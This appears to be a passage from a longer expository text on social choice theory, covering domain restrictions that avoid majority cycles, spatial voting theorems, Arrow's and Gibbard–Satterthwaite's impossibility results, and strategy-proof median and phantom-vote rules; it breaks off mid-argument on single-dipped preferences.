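Preferences that are single-peaked on a circle don't guarantee a consistent majority ranking. Suppose three people at a factory are choosing between a morning, an evening and a night shift for a daily inspection. One ranks them morning, evening, then night; another evening, night, then morning; and the third night, morning, then evening. Each ranking is single-peaked on a line made by cutting the 24-hour circle at some point, but together they form the Condorcet profile, in which majorities prefer morning to evening, evening to night, and night to morning. Dominik Peters and Martin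 Lackner proved in 2020 that every possible pattern of majority results can arise from preferences that are single-peaked on a circle.

The same problem can occur on a straight road if some residents want a hospital close by and others want it far away. Joining the ends of the road makes a circle on which all their rankings are single-peaked.

### How many rankings each restriction admits

A restriction that allows more rankings gives people more room to disagree. The table compares the restrictions for five alternatives and an odd number of people, each of whom may hold any ranking that a given restriction allows.

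| Restriction | Rankings admitted, at most | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Single-crossing | 11 | A full ranking, identical to the middle person's |
| Single-peaked | 16 | A full ranking |
| Group-separable | 16 | A full ranking |
| Value restriction | 20 | A full ranking |
| Single-peaked on a circle | 40 | None |
| Single-peaked on a star (one centre, four branches) | 48 | A winner |
| None | 120 | None |

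With five alternatives, a single-crossing set can contain at most eleven different rankings. Each new ranking along the line reverses at least one pair of alternatives, and no pair can reverse twice, so the ten pairs allow at most ten changes after the first ranking. On a star, many rankings are allowed because each one only has to put the centre first or second.

Mathematicians have spent decades looking for the largest lists that rule out majority cycles. In 1978 one of them, R. C. Johnson, conjectured that no such list could be longer than the single-peaked one. A counterexample appeared in 1984, but John Craven, unaware of it, made the same conjecture again in 1992. Peter Fishburn then found a systematic way to beat the single-peaked list. He numbered the alternatives and required that, in every three, the one with the middle number never comes first if that number is odd and never comes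 last if it is even. For four alternatives, a to d, this gives nine rankings:

abcd, abdc, bacd, badc, bdac, bdca, dbac, dbca, dcba

*Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) proves by computer that Fishburn's lists are the largest possible for up to seven alternatives. For eight alternatives, *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives* (2023) reports a list of 224 rankings, two more than Fishburn's, and proves that no such list is longer.

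The exact maximum for nine or more alternatives is unknown. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026) gives larger lists than any previously known for every number of alternatives from 9 to 25. For up to 20 alternatives, the researchers took two copies of a large list, each missing a different alternative, matched them where they overlapped, and used a supercomputer to search for restrictions on the remaining sets of three alternatives.

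| Alternatives | Single-crossing | Single-peaked or group-separable | Largest known list without cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 (maximum) |
| 6 | 16 | 32 | 45 (maximum) |
| 8 | 29 | 128 | 224 (maximum) |
| 10 | 46 | 512 | 1,104 |
| 20 | 191 | 524,288 | 3,155,366 |

The results of Karpov and colleagues also imply that, in the long run, each added alternative multiplies the maximum by at least 2.198, while the single-peaked list doubles.

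These records are of little use to an electorate because they allow few alternatives to be ranked first. In Fishburn's nine rankings, c is never ranked first. In the record list for 12 alternatives, only four are ever ranked first, and in those for 20, at most six are.

A long list may also leave many opinions far from any ranking it permits. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* measures this as the average number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn a random ranking into the nearest permitted one. With six alternatives, the average is about 3.5 for Fishburn's list of 45 rankings, but only 2.6 for a group-separable list of 32. In that list, everyone puts one alternative either first or last, then puts a second one at the top or bottom of the remaining places, and so on. No other cycle-free list for six alternatives has a lower average. So the restriction that permits the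 most rankings is not necessarily the best one for accommodating varied opinions.

### The ring of six rankings

With three alternatives, there is a simple picture of what value restriction does. Place each ranking beside the two that differ from it by one swap of neighbours, and the six form a ring:

abc – acb – cab – cba – bca – bac – abc

The two Condorcet profiles alternate around the ring. Each kind of value restriction removes one ranking from each of them and breaks the ring.

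| Example | Rankings removed | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| a is never best | abc and acb, which are neighbours | One stretch of four |
| c is never worst | abc and bac, which are neighbours | One stretch of four |
| b is never in the middle | abc and cba, which are opposite | Two stretches of two |

Majority voting can still produce a cycle after the ring is broken. For example, removing only abc leaves a stretch of five rankings that includes acb, cba and bac, which form a Condorcet profile.

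Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, uses shapes of this kind to study which domains allow a reasonable rule. In Fang's version, people may also submit ties, and neighbouring rankings meet at a tie. For example, abc and acb meet at the ranking that puts a first and ties b with c. With four alternatives, the rankings cover the surface of a ball instead of forming a ring. Fang considers rules that always return a ranking from the same domain and meet three conditions:

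- *Unanimity*: if everyone submits the same ranking, the group adopts it.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who submits which ranking.
- *Face-monotonicity*: if people replace some of their strict preferences with ties, the group's ranking can change only by replacing strict preferences with ties.

Fang proves that if such a rule exists, every connected piece of the domain is contractible, meaning it can shrink to a point while staying within itself. An arc of the ring is contractible, but the whole ring and the surface of a ball are not. Therefore, no rule for the full domain meets all three conditions if the domain excludes the ranking that ties everything.

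This resembles Arrow's theorem, but it doesn't assume IIA, and its anonymity condition is much stronger than the absence of a dictator. Fang leaves open the converse, whether a suitable rule exists on every domain that passes. Majority voting can still cycle even on a domain that passes. For example, the stretch of five is contractible, and a rule that picks the submitted ranking nearest to one end of it meets all three of Fang's conditions, but majority voting can cycle there. If people may not submit ties, the theorem rules out no domain, because the rankings are then separate points and every point is contractible.

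### Rules other than majority voting

Majority voting can fail on the stretch of five, but another rule might still satisfy Arrow's remaining conditions. Kalai and Muller (1977) found a test that determines whether such a rule exists for any given list of permitted rankings, assuming that neither the individual rankings nor the group's contain ties.

Whether a restriction allows a non-dictatorial rule doesn't depend on the number of people. If such a rule exists for two people, a larger group can apply it to two of its members and ignore the rest. If one exists for a larger group, one also exists for two people, though this is harder to prove. So it is enough to study two people.

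Under a two-person rule, each person is decisive for some ordered pairs of alternatives. If person 1 is decisive for all of them, person 1 is a dictator. If person 1 is decisive for none, except where the two people can never disagree, person 2 is a dictator. A non-dictatorial rule must therefore make person 1 decisive for some, but not all, of the pairs on which they can disagree. Transitivity restricts the choice of pairs, because being decisive for some pairs can make a person decisive for others. The links below apply when people can disagree both about x and y and about x and z.

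| Permitted rankings | Consequences for a person's power |
|---|---|
| xyz and yzx | Being decisive for x over y implies being decisive for x over z. Being decisive for z over x implies being decisive for y over x. |
| xyz | Being decisive for x over y and for y over z implies being decisive for x over z. Being decisive for z over x implies being decisive for y over x or for z over y. |

The links that require both xyz and yzx to be permitted rankings are the step in Arrow's proof that spreads power from one pair of alternatives to another. A non-dictatorial rule exists exactly when some set of pairs, neither too large nor too small, satisfies all the links. If all six rankings of every three alternatives are permitted, the links spread power from any pair to every other, so no such set exists and Arrow's theorem follows.

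A suitable set does exist on the stretch of five rankings. Let person 1 be decisive for c over a and for nothing else. Every link that starts from "c over a" requires the missing ranking abc, so person 1 does not become decisive for any other pair. The resulting rule copies person 2's ranking, except that it puts c above a whenever person 1 does. The result is always transitive because, without abc, a and c are adjacent whenever person 2 puts a above c, so swapping them doesn't change how either compares with b.

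Removing a single ranking from the six is therefore enough to escape Arrow's theorem, but a group would hardly welcome the resulting rule, since person 2 decides nearly everything. Kalai and Muller's criterion shows whether a dictator is avoidable, not whether people can share power fairly. It also allows more attractive rules, such as one for single-peaked preferences that makes each person decisive for every alternative over any other to its right. For two council members choosing a tax rate, this is the earlier rule that breaks ties in favour of the lower rate.

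In 2008 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin published a theorem about which rule for choosing a winner works on the most domains when the electorate is very large. They required a rule to treat people equally, treat alternatives equally, respect unanimous preferences, almost always produce a single winner, and keep the same winner when a losing alternative withdraws. They proved that if any rule meets these conditions on some domain, majority voting meets them there too. For essentially any other rule, there is also a domain on which majority voting meets the conditions and the other rule does not.

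Counting first choices works on far fewer domains. In the earlier election, it elects Alice, but Bob would win if Carol withdrew. If the candidates stand on a line in the order Alice, Bob, Carol and everyone's preferences are single-peaked on it, majority voting elects Bob in both cases. Markström and colleagues show that counting first choices is immune to such withdrawals only on "never best" domains, where at most two alternatives can be anyone's favourite. The Borda count is immune only on domains that become exponentially smaller than the single-peaked one as the number of alternatives grows.

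## Restrictions that do not help: several dimensions and division problems

A restriction can exclude most rankings and still allow majority voting to cycle. This happens in two common situations: when the alternatives differ in more than one respect, and when a group divides something among its own members.

### Choosing a site on a map

Suppose three people are choosing a site for a library on open ground, and each wants it as near to home as possible. Their rankings would be single-peaked if the homes and sites all lay along one road, but here they are points on a map, with coordinates in kilometres. Site a is at (0, 0), b is at (4, 0) and c is at (2, 3.5).

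| Home | Distance to a | Distance to b | Distance to c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, at (1, 0) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.64 | abc |
| Person 2, at (4, 1) | 4.12 | 1.00 | 3.20 | bca |
| Person 3, at (1, 3) | 3.16 | 4.24 | 1.12 | cab |

These rankings form the Condorcet profile, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Anyone who knows where the three people live can work out their full rankings, but that doesn't prevent the cycle.

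Preferences like these are *Euclidean*. Each person has an *ideal point* and prefers whichever alternative is closer to it in straight-line distance. Political scientists use the same model for policies. In an example from *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002), the coordinates are the budgets for services such as police and refuse collection.

### Plott's condition

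A library at (2, 1) would beat all three of these sites, but other sites would beat it in turn. In 1967 Charles Plott found a condition under which some point is unbeaten. Suppose that preferences are Euclidean, the number of people is odd and no two people share an ideal point. Then a point is unbeaten exactly when it is one person's ideal point and the other ideal points can be paired so that the two in each pair lie in opposite directions from it, though not necessarily at equal distances.

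Such a point wins because any move away from it brings the outcome closer to at most one member of each pair. The person whose ideal point it is also opposes every move, so a majority always objects.

For example, if five people have ideal points at (3, 3), (1, 3), (4, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 5), then (3, 3) beats everything else. If the third ideal point moves from (4, 3) to (4, 4), the symmetry is gone, and (2.9, 3.3) beats (3, 3) by three votes to two.

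A *median line* has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it, and in two dimensions there is one in every direction. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) states that a point is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. This condition is much harder to meet than the one on a single axis, where there is just one median.

*Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends Plott's result to a large electorate, treated as a continuous distribution of voters. With Euclidean preferences, every wedge with its tip at the winning point must contain as many voters as the opposite wedge. Gokturk notes in *Pair-Wise Pareto Optimality, Number Of Voters, And The Existence Of Majority Rule* that for other kinds of preferences, Plott's pairing is sufficient but not always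 necessary.

The restrictions that work for separate alternatives also help little when people choose from a space of several dimensions. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, showed that when preferences in such a space are smooth and convex, even modest differences in taste violate the known restrictions. For most purposes, these restrictions are probably not much weaker than requiring everyone to have the same preferences.

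### Where a series of votes can lead

If every point loses to some other point, a series of majority votes can lead far from the starting point. The table shows three votes among the people choosing a library site, starting from (2, 1). Each new site beats the one above it.

| Site | Distance from person 1 | Distance from person 2 | Distance from person 3 | Supporters against the site above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
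| (2, 1) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.24 | – |
| (3.2, 2.8) | 3.56 | 1.97 | 2.21 | 2 and 3 |
| (−1.1, 2.8) | 3.50 | 5.41 | 2.11 | 1 and 3 |
| (1, −3.4) | 3.40 | 5.33 | 6.40 | 1 and 2 |

The final site is farther from all three homes than the first, so everyone would vote to go back. Each proposal is a site just short of the current one's mirror image across a line through two people's homes. The mirror image is as far from each of those homes as the current site is, so a point just short of it is slightly nearer to both.

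In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey proved that if voters have Euclidean preferences and every point loses a majority vote to some other point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. In 1978, Norman Schofield proved a version for smooth preferences and found conditions under which the path can be continuous. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the result to continuous preferences, provided that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Almost all points then belong to one cycle, except under extremely restrictive conditions.

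These theorems establish that a path exists, but they don't predict that a group will follow it. Feld and colleagues list what someone who controls the agenda would need in order to use such a path:

- They must know everyone's preferences.
- People must vote for a proposal even if they prefer it only slightly.
- People must vote honestly each time, without looking ahead to later votes.
- The existing policy must enter the voting at the start, not at the end.
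- There must be no limit on how many proposals the agenda contains or how much they differ.

The fourth requirement fails under ordinary parliamentary procedure, which puts the existing policy in the last vote, so the outcome must beat that policy directly. If (2, 1) were the existing site, everyone would vote against building at (1, −3.4).

Some political scientists concluded from the theorems that "anything can happen" under majority rule, and that a science of politics was therefore impossible. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) reject that conclusion in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*.

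### The pull of the centre

Feld and colleagues use the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, to measure how far votes can move the outcome. If an unbeaten point exists, the yolk shrinks to that point. For the three people choosing a library, the yolk's centre is near (1.9, 1.3) and its radius is about 0.9 kilometres.

One vote can move the outcome away from the centre by at most twice the radius, and k votes by at most 2k times the radius. In the table, the site's distance from the centre grew from 0.3 kilometres to 2.0, then 3.4, then 4.8. Moving inwards is much easier, since it takes at most two votes to reach any point nearer to the centre than the current one.

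Moving policy outwards requires large swings from one side to the other, and groups often resist large changes. Feld and colleagues give an example in which the yolk has radius 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 from the current policy. One vote can then move policy from a distance of 10 from the yolk's center to at most 10.6, or from 30 to at most 30.2.

Voters who look ahead limit the drift further. A point x *covers* y if x beats y, beats everything that y beats, and at least ties with everything that y ties with. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that if voters know the whole agenda and vote strategically, the outcome cannot be a point that the existing policy covers, so it lies at most four radii farther out than that policy. If they start from (2, 1), they cannot reach the last site in the table.

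The points that nothing covers form the *uncovered set*, and all of them lie within four radii of the yolk's centre. According to Feld and colleagues, McKelvey showed in 1986 that several kinds of political competition lead to outcomes in this set. With three voters this is a weak guarantee, because a circle that size contains all three homes and much else. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in larger groups, but that depends on how opinions are spread, and it might not be small in a divided electorate.

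### Two axes exclude very little

Single-peakedness can be generalised to two axes. Elkind and colleagues study a definition under which nobody may rank b below both a and c if b is between them on both axes. They prove that every profile with four or fewer alternatives meets this definition for some pair of axes.

For four alternatives, the axes abcd and bdac are enough, because no alternative lies between the same two others on both axes. For example, among a, b and c, the middle one is b on the first axis and a on the second. The definition therefore permits all 24 rankings, including those that form a cycle.

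Any two axes exclude some rankings of five alternatives, but three axes can allow every ranking of up to 16 alternatives. Finding that many real voters' rankings fit two axes is therefore weak evidence of structure.

Requiring preferences to be Euclidean also rules nothing out if the number of dimensions is unlimited. Any profile of rankings of m alternatives is Euclidean in m − 1 dimensions, so an analyst can always place the voters and alternatives so that every voter prefers nearer alternatives to farther ones.

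### Arrow's theorem on a map

In 1984 the economist Kim Border showed that no rule, including majority voting, meets Arrow's conditions in an unbounded space of two or more dimensions where people may have any Euclidean preferences. Real policies have limits, such as a budget, so *Arrow's Theorem in Spatial Environments* (Ehlers and Storcken, 2002) extended the result to bounded regions. Any rule that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA there has a dictator.

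A coalition's power spreads differently on a single axis. If preferences over tax rates are single-peaked and a coalition is decisive for 20% over 30%, it is also decisive for 20% over 40% and for 25% over 30%. But it need not be decisive for 10% over 20%, or for any higher rate over a lower one, so other coalitions can be decisive for those pairs.

On a map, any three sites that form an acute triangle can be ranked in all six orders. For the library sites a, b and c, the lines halfway between each pair of sites meet near (2, 1.2) and divide the map into six regions, one for each ranking. By Arrow's theorem, one person is then a dictator over those three sites, and overlapping triangles extend that person's power to the rest of the map.

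The region has to be connected. If the possible sites are on two small islands far apart, everyone prefers any site on the island with their ideal point to any site on the other. One person can then rank the two islands and the sites on one of them, while another person ranks the sites on the other. This is similar to the council letting its head of education rank the school sites.

### Dividing a fixed sum

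Suppose three people are dividing 100 units of money, and each cares only about their own share. They consider three splits.

| Split | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Person 1 ranks the three splits xzy, person 2 yxz and person 3 zyx. So y beats x, z beats y and x beats z, each by two votes to one. Every other split can also be beaten, because if anyone has a positive share, the other two can vote to take it and divide it between them. Even the nearly equal split (34, 33, 33) loses to (0, 50, 50).

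Although majority voting fails, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to this case. If everyone always wants more money and cares about nothing else, only one profile is possible. IIA compares different profiles, so it has no effect. The group could, for example, rank the splits by their smallest share. That ranking is complete and transitive, satisfies weak Pareto and doesn't follow any one person's preferences.

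This way of avoiding the impossibility requires a single good that everybody wants. When there are two or more goods and people's tastes differ, Arrow's theorem usually applies again.

### Saturating domains

Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite explained in 1979 why ordinary economic assumptions rarely avoid Arrow's theorem. Their explanation, which Le Breton and Weymark set out in detail, uses *free triples* and *nontrivial pairs*. A free triple is a set of three alternatives that people may rank in any way, including ties. A pair is nontrivial if people may rank it in more than one way.

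A domain is *saturating* if it has at least two nontrivial pairs and a chain of free triples connects any two of them, with each triple sharing a pair with the next. If everyone has the same set of permitted rankings and that set is saturating, every rule that satisfies weak Pareto and IIA has a dictator.

The proof applies Arrow's theorem to each free triple, which gives a dictator for those three alternatives. Neighbouring triples in the chain share a pair, and two people cannot both dictate the order of the same pair, so the same person is the dictator for every triple in the chain. Everybody has the same preference on the remaining pairs, so by weak Pareto the group has that preference too.

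Suppose a town is choosing how many parks and roads to provide. Economists usually assume that people want more of both and like a mixture of two packages at least as much as the worse of the two. These assumptions exclude a great many rankings. Nobody may prefer one park and one road to two of each, for instance. But take these three packages:

- one park and four roads
- two parks and two roads
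- four parks and one road

Someone who cares only about the total will rank the middle package last, while someone who values balance may rank it first. The three packages form a free triple, meaning that the allowed preferences include every possible ranking of them. Chains of such triples connect all the nontrivial pairs, so Arrow's theorem holds.

When a town divides a fixed budget between two services, people who like mixtures have single-peaked preferences, as in the earlier example of schools and roads. Adding a third service makes the choice two-dimensional, since the town can then set two of the amounts independently.

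Le Breton and Weymark describe one case with two public goods, such as parks and roads, where a rule can meet Arrow's conditions. If each person would always trade parks for roads at their own fixed rate, the group can adopt the ranking of the person with the median rate. This does not work with three or more goods.

Knowing a little more about people's tastes doesn't help either. Suppose we know only that everyone's preferences are continuous, that everyone prefers more of every public good, and how everyone ranks the two options in each of a finite list of pairs. James Redekop's work from 1991 implies that, with two or more goods, Arrow's theorem still holds however long the list is.

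When goods are private and people are selfish, each person cares only about their own share, so the permitted rankings differ between people. In 1983, Kim Border found a rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions in this case, but it is hardly an improvement on dictatorship. With two people, the rule follows person 2's preferences whenever both receive something. Person 2 is not a dictator only because the rule ranks outcomes where person 1 alone receives something above those where person 2 alone does. If everyone must receive something, person 2 is a dictator.

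Assigning indivisible objects gives a similar result. Suppose several flatmates each receive one room and care only about their own room. With four or more flatmates, Arrow's conditions force a dictator. With three, the six possible assignments form two groups of three, and a different person can dictate the order within each group.

### Deciding one issue at a time

A group that needs a decision rather than a full ranking can vote on each dimension separately. Gerald Kramer studied this approach in 1972, and Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) used it to respond to McKelvey's theorem. Legislatures do something similar when they give each subject to a different committee.

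For the library, the median east–west and north–south coordinates of the homes are both 1, so separate votes on each coordinate choose (1, 1). No proposal that changes only one coordinate can beat it. Persons 2 and 3 both prefer (2, 2), but the procedure doesn't allow proposals that change both coordinates. The outcome is therefore stable because of this rule, not because of any agreement among the voters.

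The result also depends on how the group defines the issues. If the three people instead vote along the north-east and south-east directions, the medians lead to (2.5, 1.5). Whoever defines the issues therefore has some of the power over the result that the chair had by setting the order of the votes.

With three or more dimensions, voting on each one separately can produce an outcome that everybody likes less than some alternative. Suppose three people have ideal points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where each number is the spending on one project in millions. The median on every project is zero, so they fund nothing. But all three would prefer to spend a third of a million on each project, because that is 0.82 from each person's ideal point and funding nothing is 1 away.

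So far, a person's favourite level on one issue has not depended on the others. When it does, voting on each issue separately can produce a bad outcome, even with two yes-or-no issues. Suppose a town is considering a swimming pool and a sports hall, and two of its three councillors think the town cannot afford both.

| Councillor | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pool only, hall only, neither, both |
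| 2 | Hall only, pool only, neither, both |
| 3 | Both, pool only, hall only, neither |

If they vote on the two buildings at the same time, each according to their favourite plan, the pool and the hall each win by two votes to one. The town builds both, although each of the other plans would beat this one in a majority vote. "Pool only" is the Condorcet winner.

Announcing the first result before the second vote prevents this, but the outcome then depends on the order of the votes. If the pool comes first and councillors vote for their favourites, the pool wins, and councillors 1 and 2 then reject the hall. If the hall comes first, it wins, and the same two reject the pool. Councillors who know one another's rankings and look ahead would choose "pool only" in either order.

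Separate votes on each dimension can also remove the incentive to misreport in some settings, which the next section discusses.

### Requiring more than half

Another remedy is to require more than a simple majority to change the existing policy. Without restrictions on preferences this does little, because cycles are possible under any requirement short of unanimity. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a 64% requirement prevents cycles if people's attitudes are similar enough. One of their conditions restricts individual preferences, and Euclidean preferences meet it. The other is, roughly, that opinions across the population are most concentrated in one region and thin out around it, with no separate camps.

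Under these conditions, the average of everyone's ideal points is unbeatable. For any rival, a straight line separates its supporters from the average. If voters' ideal points are spread evenly over a triangle, a line through the average can leave at most five-ninths of them, or about 56%, on one side, so no rival can win more than that. The limit rises with the number of dimensions but never exceeds about 63.2%.

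The drawback is a bias towards the existing policy. A proposal with 60% support fails, and many different policies may be unbeatable at once. The group has a stable choice but still lacks a complete and transitive ranking.

The result also relies on a large population with a smooth spread of opinion. In a group of three, two votes are 67%, so the cycle among the library sites would persist under a 64% requirement. Division problems are worse because 99 out of 100 selfish people can always vote to take the remaining person's share, and only requiring unanimity would protect it.

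## Rules that leave no reason to misreport

A consistent group ranking is of little use if the ballots behind it are false. Under many rules, people can get a result they prefer by submitting a ranking they don't hold. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain this way, whatever the others submit.

The Borda count fails this test even when everyone's true preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the five council members use it to choose a tax rate, with four points for a first place and none for a last. On their true rankings, 20 and 30 tie for first with 12 points each, and 40 has 11. If Person 5, whose true ranking is 50-40-30-20-10, submits 40-50-10-30-20 instead, 40 wins with 12 points, and 20 and 30 get 11 each. Person 5 prefers 40 to both 20 and 30, so they gain from misreporting however the council would have broken the tie.

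### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that this problem is nearly universal. Their theorem concerns rules that choose one winner, which the textbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* calls resolute rules. If such a rule is strategy-proof, gives a result for every logically possible profile, and lets at least three alternatives win, then it has a dictator, which here means a person whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

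Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two possible winners. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is also strategy-proof, but the theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the profile doesn't determine the winner.

The original proofs used Arrow's theorem by building a group ranking from a strategy-proof rule under which every alternative can win. In this ranking, x is above y if x wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with each person's order of the two unchanged.

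- **One of the two must win.** If everyone ranks x first, x wins. To see this, start from a profile where x wins and change the ballots one at a time to put x first. Anyone whose change made x lose could gain by going back to the old ballot. Now suppose a third alternative won with x and y in the top two places on every ballot. Let the people who rank y first swap the two, one at a time. No swap can make x or y win, because the person swapping would gain. Yet at the end everyone ranks x first, so x must win, which is a contradiction.
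- **The ranking satisfies weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers x to y, x is first on every ballot and wins.
- **The ranking satisfies IIA.** Change the rest of the ballots one at a time, leaving each person's order of x and y alone. If one person's change turned the winner from x into y, that person would gain by submitting one of the two ballots when the other was true.

A similar argument shows that the ranking is transitive. By Arrow's theorem, it has a dictator, whose favourite always wins under the original rule. The proof also gives a reason to care about IIA, a condition people have done little to justify, because a group ranking built from a strategy-proof rule has to satisfy it.

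### The mean and the median

As with Arrow's theorem, restricting the domain can avoid the problem, but averaging rewards misreporting even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose three people with such preferences choose a number from 0 to 100 by taking the mean of their reports, and their peaks are 30, 40 and 50. If all three report honestly, the mean is 40. If the first person reports 0 instead of 30, the mean falls to 30, that person's peak. The others can misreport too, and the reports may settle at 0, 20 and 100, where nobody can gain by changing theirs. The mean is then back at 40, but none of the three reports is honest. Averaging people's scores, including their scores for an AI system's answers, gives them the same reason to misreport.

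The median of the true peaks is also 40, and it stays at 40 if the first person reports 0. In general, someone whose peak is below the median cannot gain by misreporting. A false report at or below the median changes nothing, and one above it either changes nothing or raises the median, moving the result further from that person's peak. The same argument applies in reverse to someone whose peak is above the median, and a person whose peak is the median already has their favourite.

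Groups can't gain by misreporting either. To raise the median, at least one member whose peak is at or below it must report a higher number, and that member ends up worse off.

### Why the axis must be fixed in advance

With an odd number of people, the median peak is the Condorcet winner, by the median voter theorem. Elkind and colleagues give a more general argument for choosing the Condorcet winner. If a is the Condorcet winner and someone prefers b, then a majority that doesn't include that person prefers a to b. That majority remains whatever ranking the person submits, so the person cannot make b the Condorcet winner.

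This argument assumes that there is still a Condorcet winner after the false report. On the grant panel, b won when the third member submitted cba, but submitting cab created a cycle. If cba is the third member's true ranking and the chair settles cycles by holding the vote between a and b first, the third member can make their favourite, c, win by submitting cab.

A panel that had fixed the axis a, b, c beforehand could reject the ballot cab, because it ranks the middle alternative last. Without a fixed axis, the panel has no grounds to reject any ballot, because every ranking is single-peaked on some axis. In *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness*, Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011) studied groups whose preferences are single-peaked on an axis that the rules don't specify. They proved that under any procedure without a dictator, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Most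 legislatures have no official axis, so this result applies to them even when opinion runs from left to right.

With a fixed axis and an odd number of people, the full majority ranking also gives no one a reason to misreport. If someone reverses their true order of x and y, the group's result on that pair either stays the same or moves against their own preference.

### Phantom votes

The median isn't the only strategy-proof rule on a fixed axis. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, described all such rules that treat people equally and are *efficient*, meaning they never choose an alternative if there is another that everyone prefers. For n people, each of these rules adds n − 1 fixed votes, called *phantoms*, to the n reported peaks and takes the median of them all. The designer chooses the phantoms before anyone reports a peak. With peaks at 30, 40 and 50, there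 are two phantoms.

| Phantoms | All five votes in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0, 30, **40**, 50, 100 | 40, the median peak |
| 35 and 35 | 30, 35, **35**, 40, 50 | 35 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, **30**, 40, 50 | 30, the lowest peak |
| 100 and 100 | 30, 40, **50**, 100, 100 | 50, the highest peak |

Phantom votes are fixed, so the argument for the plain median still works. The total number of votes is always odd, so there is a single median even when the number of real voters is even. Because the real votes outnumber the phantoms, the result never falls outside the range of the real peaks. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) sets out the version that doesn't require efficiency, which allows n + 1 phantoms. These can outvote all the real voters, as in a rule that always returns the same number.

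The harder half of the theorem is showing that no other rules qualify. The case of two people shows why none do. Let α be the result when one person's peak is 0 and the other's is 100. A strategy-proof rule that depends only on peaks must be *uncompromising*: someone whose peak is below the result can't change it by reporting a different peak that is also below it, and the same holds for peaks above the result. Otherwise, someone with one of those two peaks could have a single-peaked ranking that let them gain by reporting the other.

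Now let the peaks be p and q, with p the lower.

- If α lies between them, moving the first person from 0 to p and the second from 100 to q leaves the result at α.
- If both peaks are above α, the result must be p. Efficiency rules out anything lower. If the result were higher than p, moving the first person down to 0 would leave it unchanged, and moving the second up to 100 could not lower it. The result for 0 and 100 would then be above α, which is a contradiction.
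- If both peaks are below α, the same reasoning gives q.

In each case the result is the median of p, q and α, so α is the single phantom.

Moulin considered only rules that use people's peaks and ignore the rest of their rankings. Weymark shows that this restriction excludes no efficient, strategy-proof rule on this domain. A designer who wants honest answers can therefore ask each person for one number, their peak.

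### Choosing where the phantoms go

Elkind and colleagues relay a useful way to think about the choice. If i people want the top of the scale and everyone else wants the bottom, the result is the i-th phantom from the bottom. A designer can decide the result for each of these extreme splits, and strategy-proofness then determines the result for every other set of peaks.

To favour the status quo, the designer places phantoms on it. If all n − 1 are there, the result moves only when everyone's peak is on the same side, and then only as far as the nearest peak. Placing fewer phantoms there makes the bias milder. On a council of nine, with two phantoms at the current tax rate and three at each end of the scale, at least six members must want to move the rate in the same direction before it changes.

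Spreading the phantoms evenly approximates the mean. With five people and a scale from 0 to 100, they go at 20, 40, 60 and 80. For the peaks 10, 20, 30, 90 and 95, the median was 30 and the mean 49. The evenly spaced phantoms give 40, and the two people at the top can't raise that by reporting 100. When every peak is at one end of the scale or the other, the result equals the mean exactly. For example, if two people want 0 and one wants 100, the result is 33⅓, whereas the plain median is 0. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021) proves that no other strategy-proof rule both matches the mean in these cases and adopts any peak that everyone shares.

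Some groups don't want to count everyone equally. Weymark attributes a version for such groups to Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti. For each point on the scale, the designer lists the coalitions that can keep the result at or below that point. The result is the lowest point at which the people with peaks there or below form a coalition listed for that point. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues connect this description with Moulin's in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021). Each phantom at or below a point reduces by one the number of people needed to keep the result at or below that point.

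The oil companies that formed a consortium in Iran in 1954 used a rule of this kind to set the country's annual output. Each company named a level, and its vote counted in proportion to its share. The consortium adopted the highest level for which companies with at least 70% of the shares had named that level or a higher one.

### Facilities that nobody wants nearby

Preferences are *single-dipped* when each person has a least favourite point on the axis and likes alternatives more the further they are from it in either direction. The people who wanted a polluting factory far from home had such preferences. Majority voting is as consistent here as with single-peaked preferences, but far fewer rules are strategy-proof.

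Suppose two people must choose between a left, a middle and a right site, L, M and R. The first lives at the right end and ranks them LMR. The second lives at the left end and ranks them RML. The middle site looks like a fair compromise, since neither ranks it last. But no efficient, strategy-proof rule can choose it:

- If the rule chose M, consider what happens when the first person's ranking is LRM instead. L can't win, or the person with ranking LMR would have submitted LRM. M can't win either, because both people now prefer R. So R wins.
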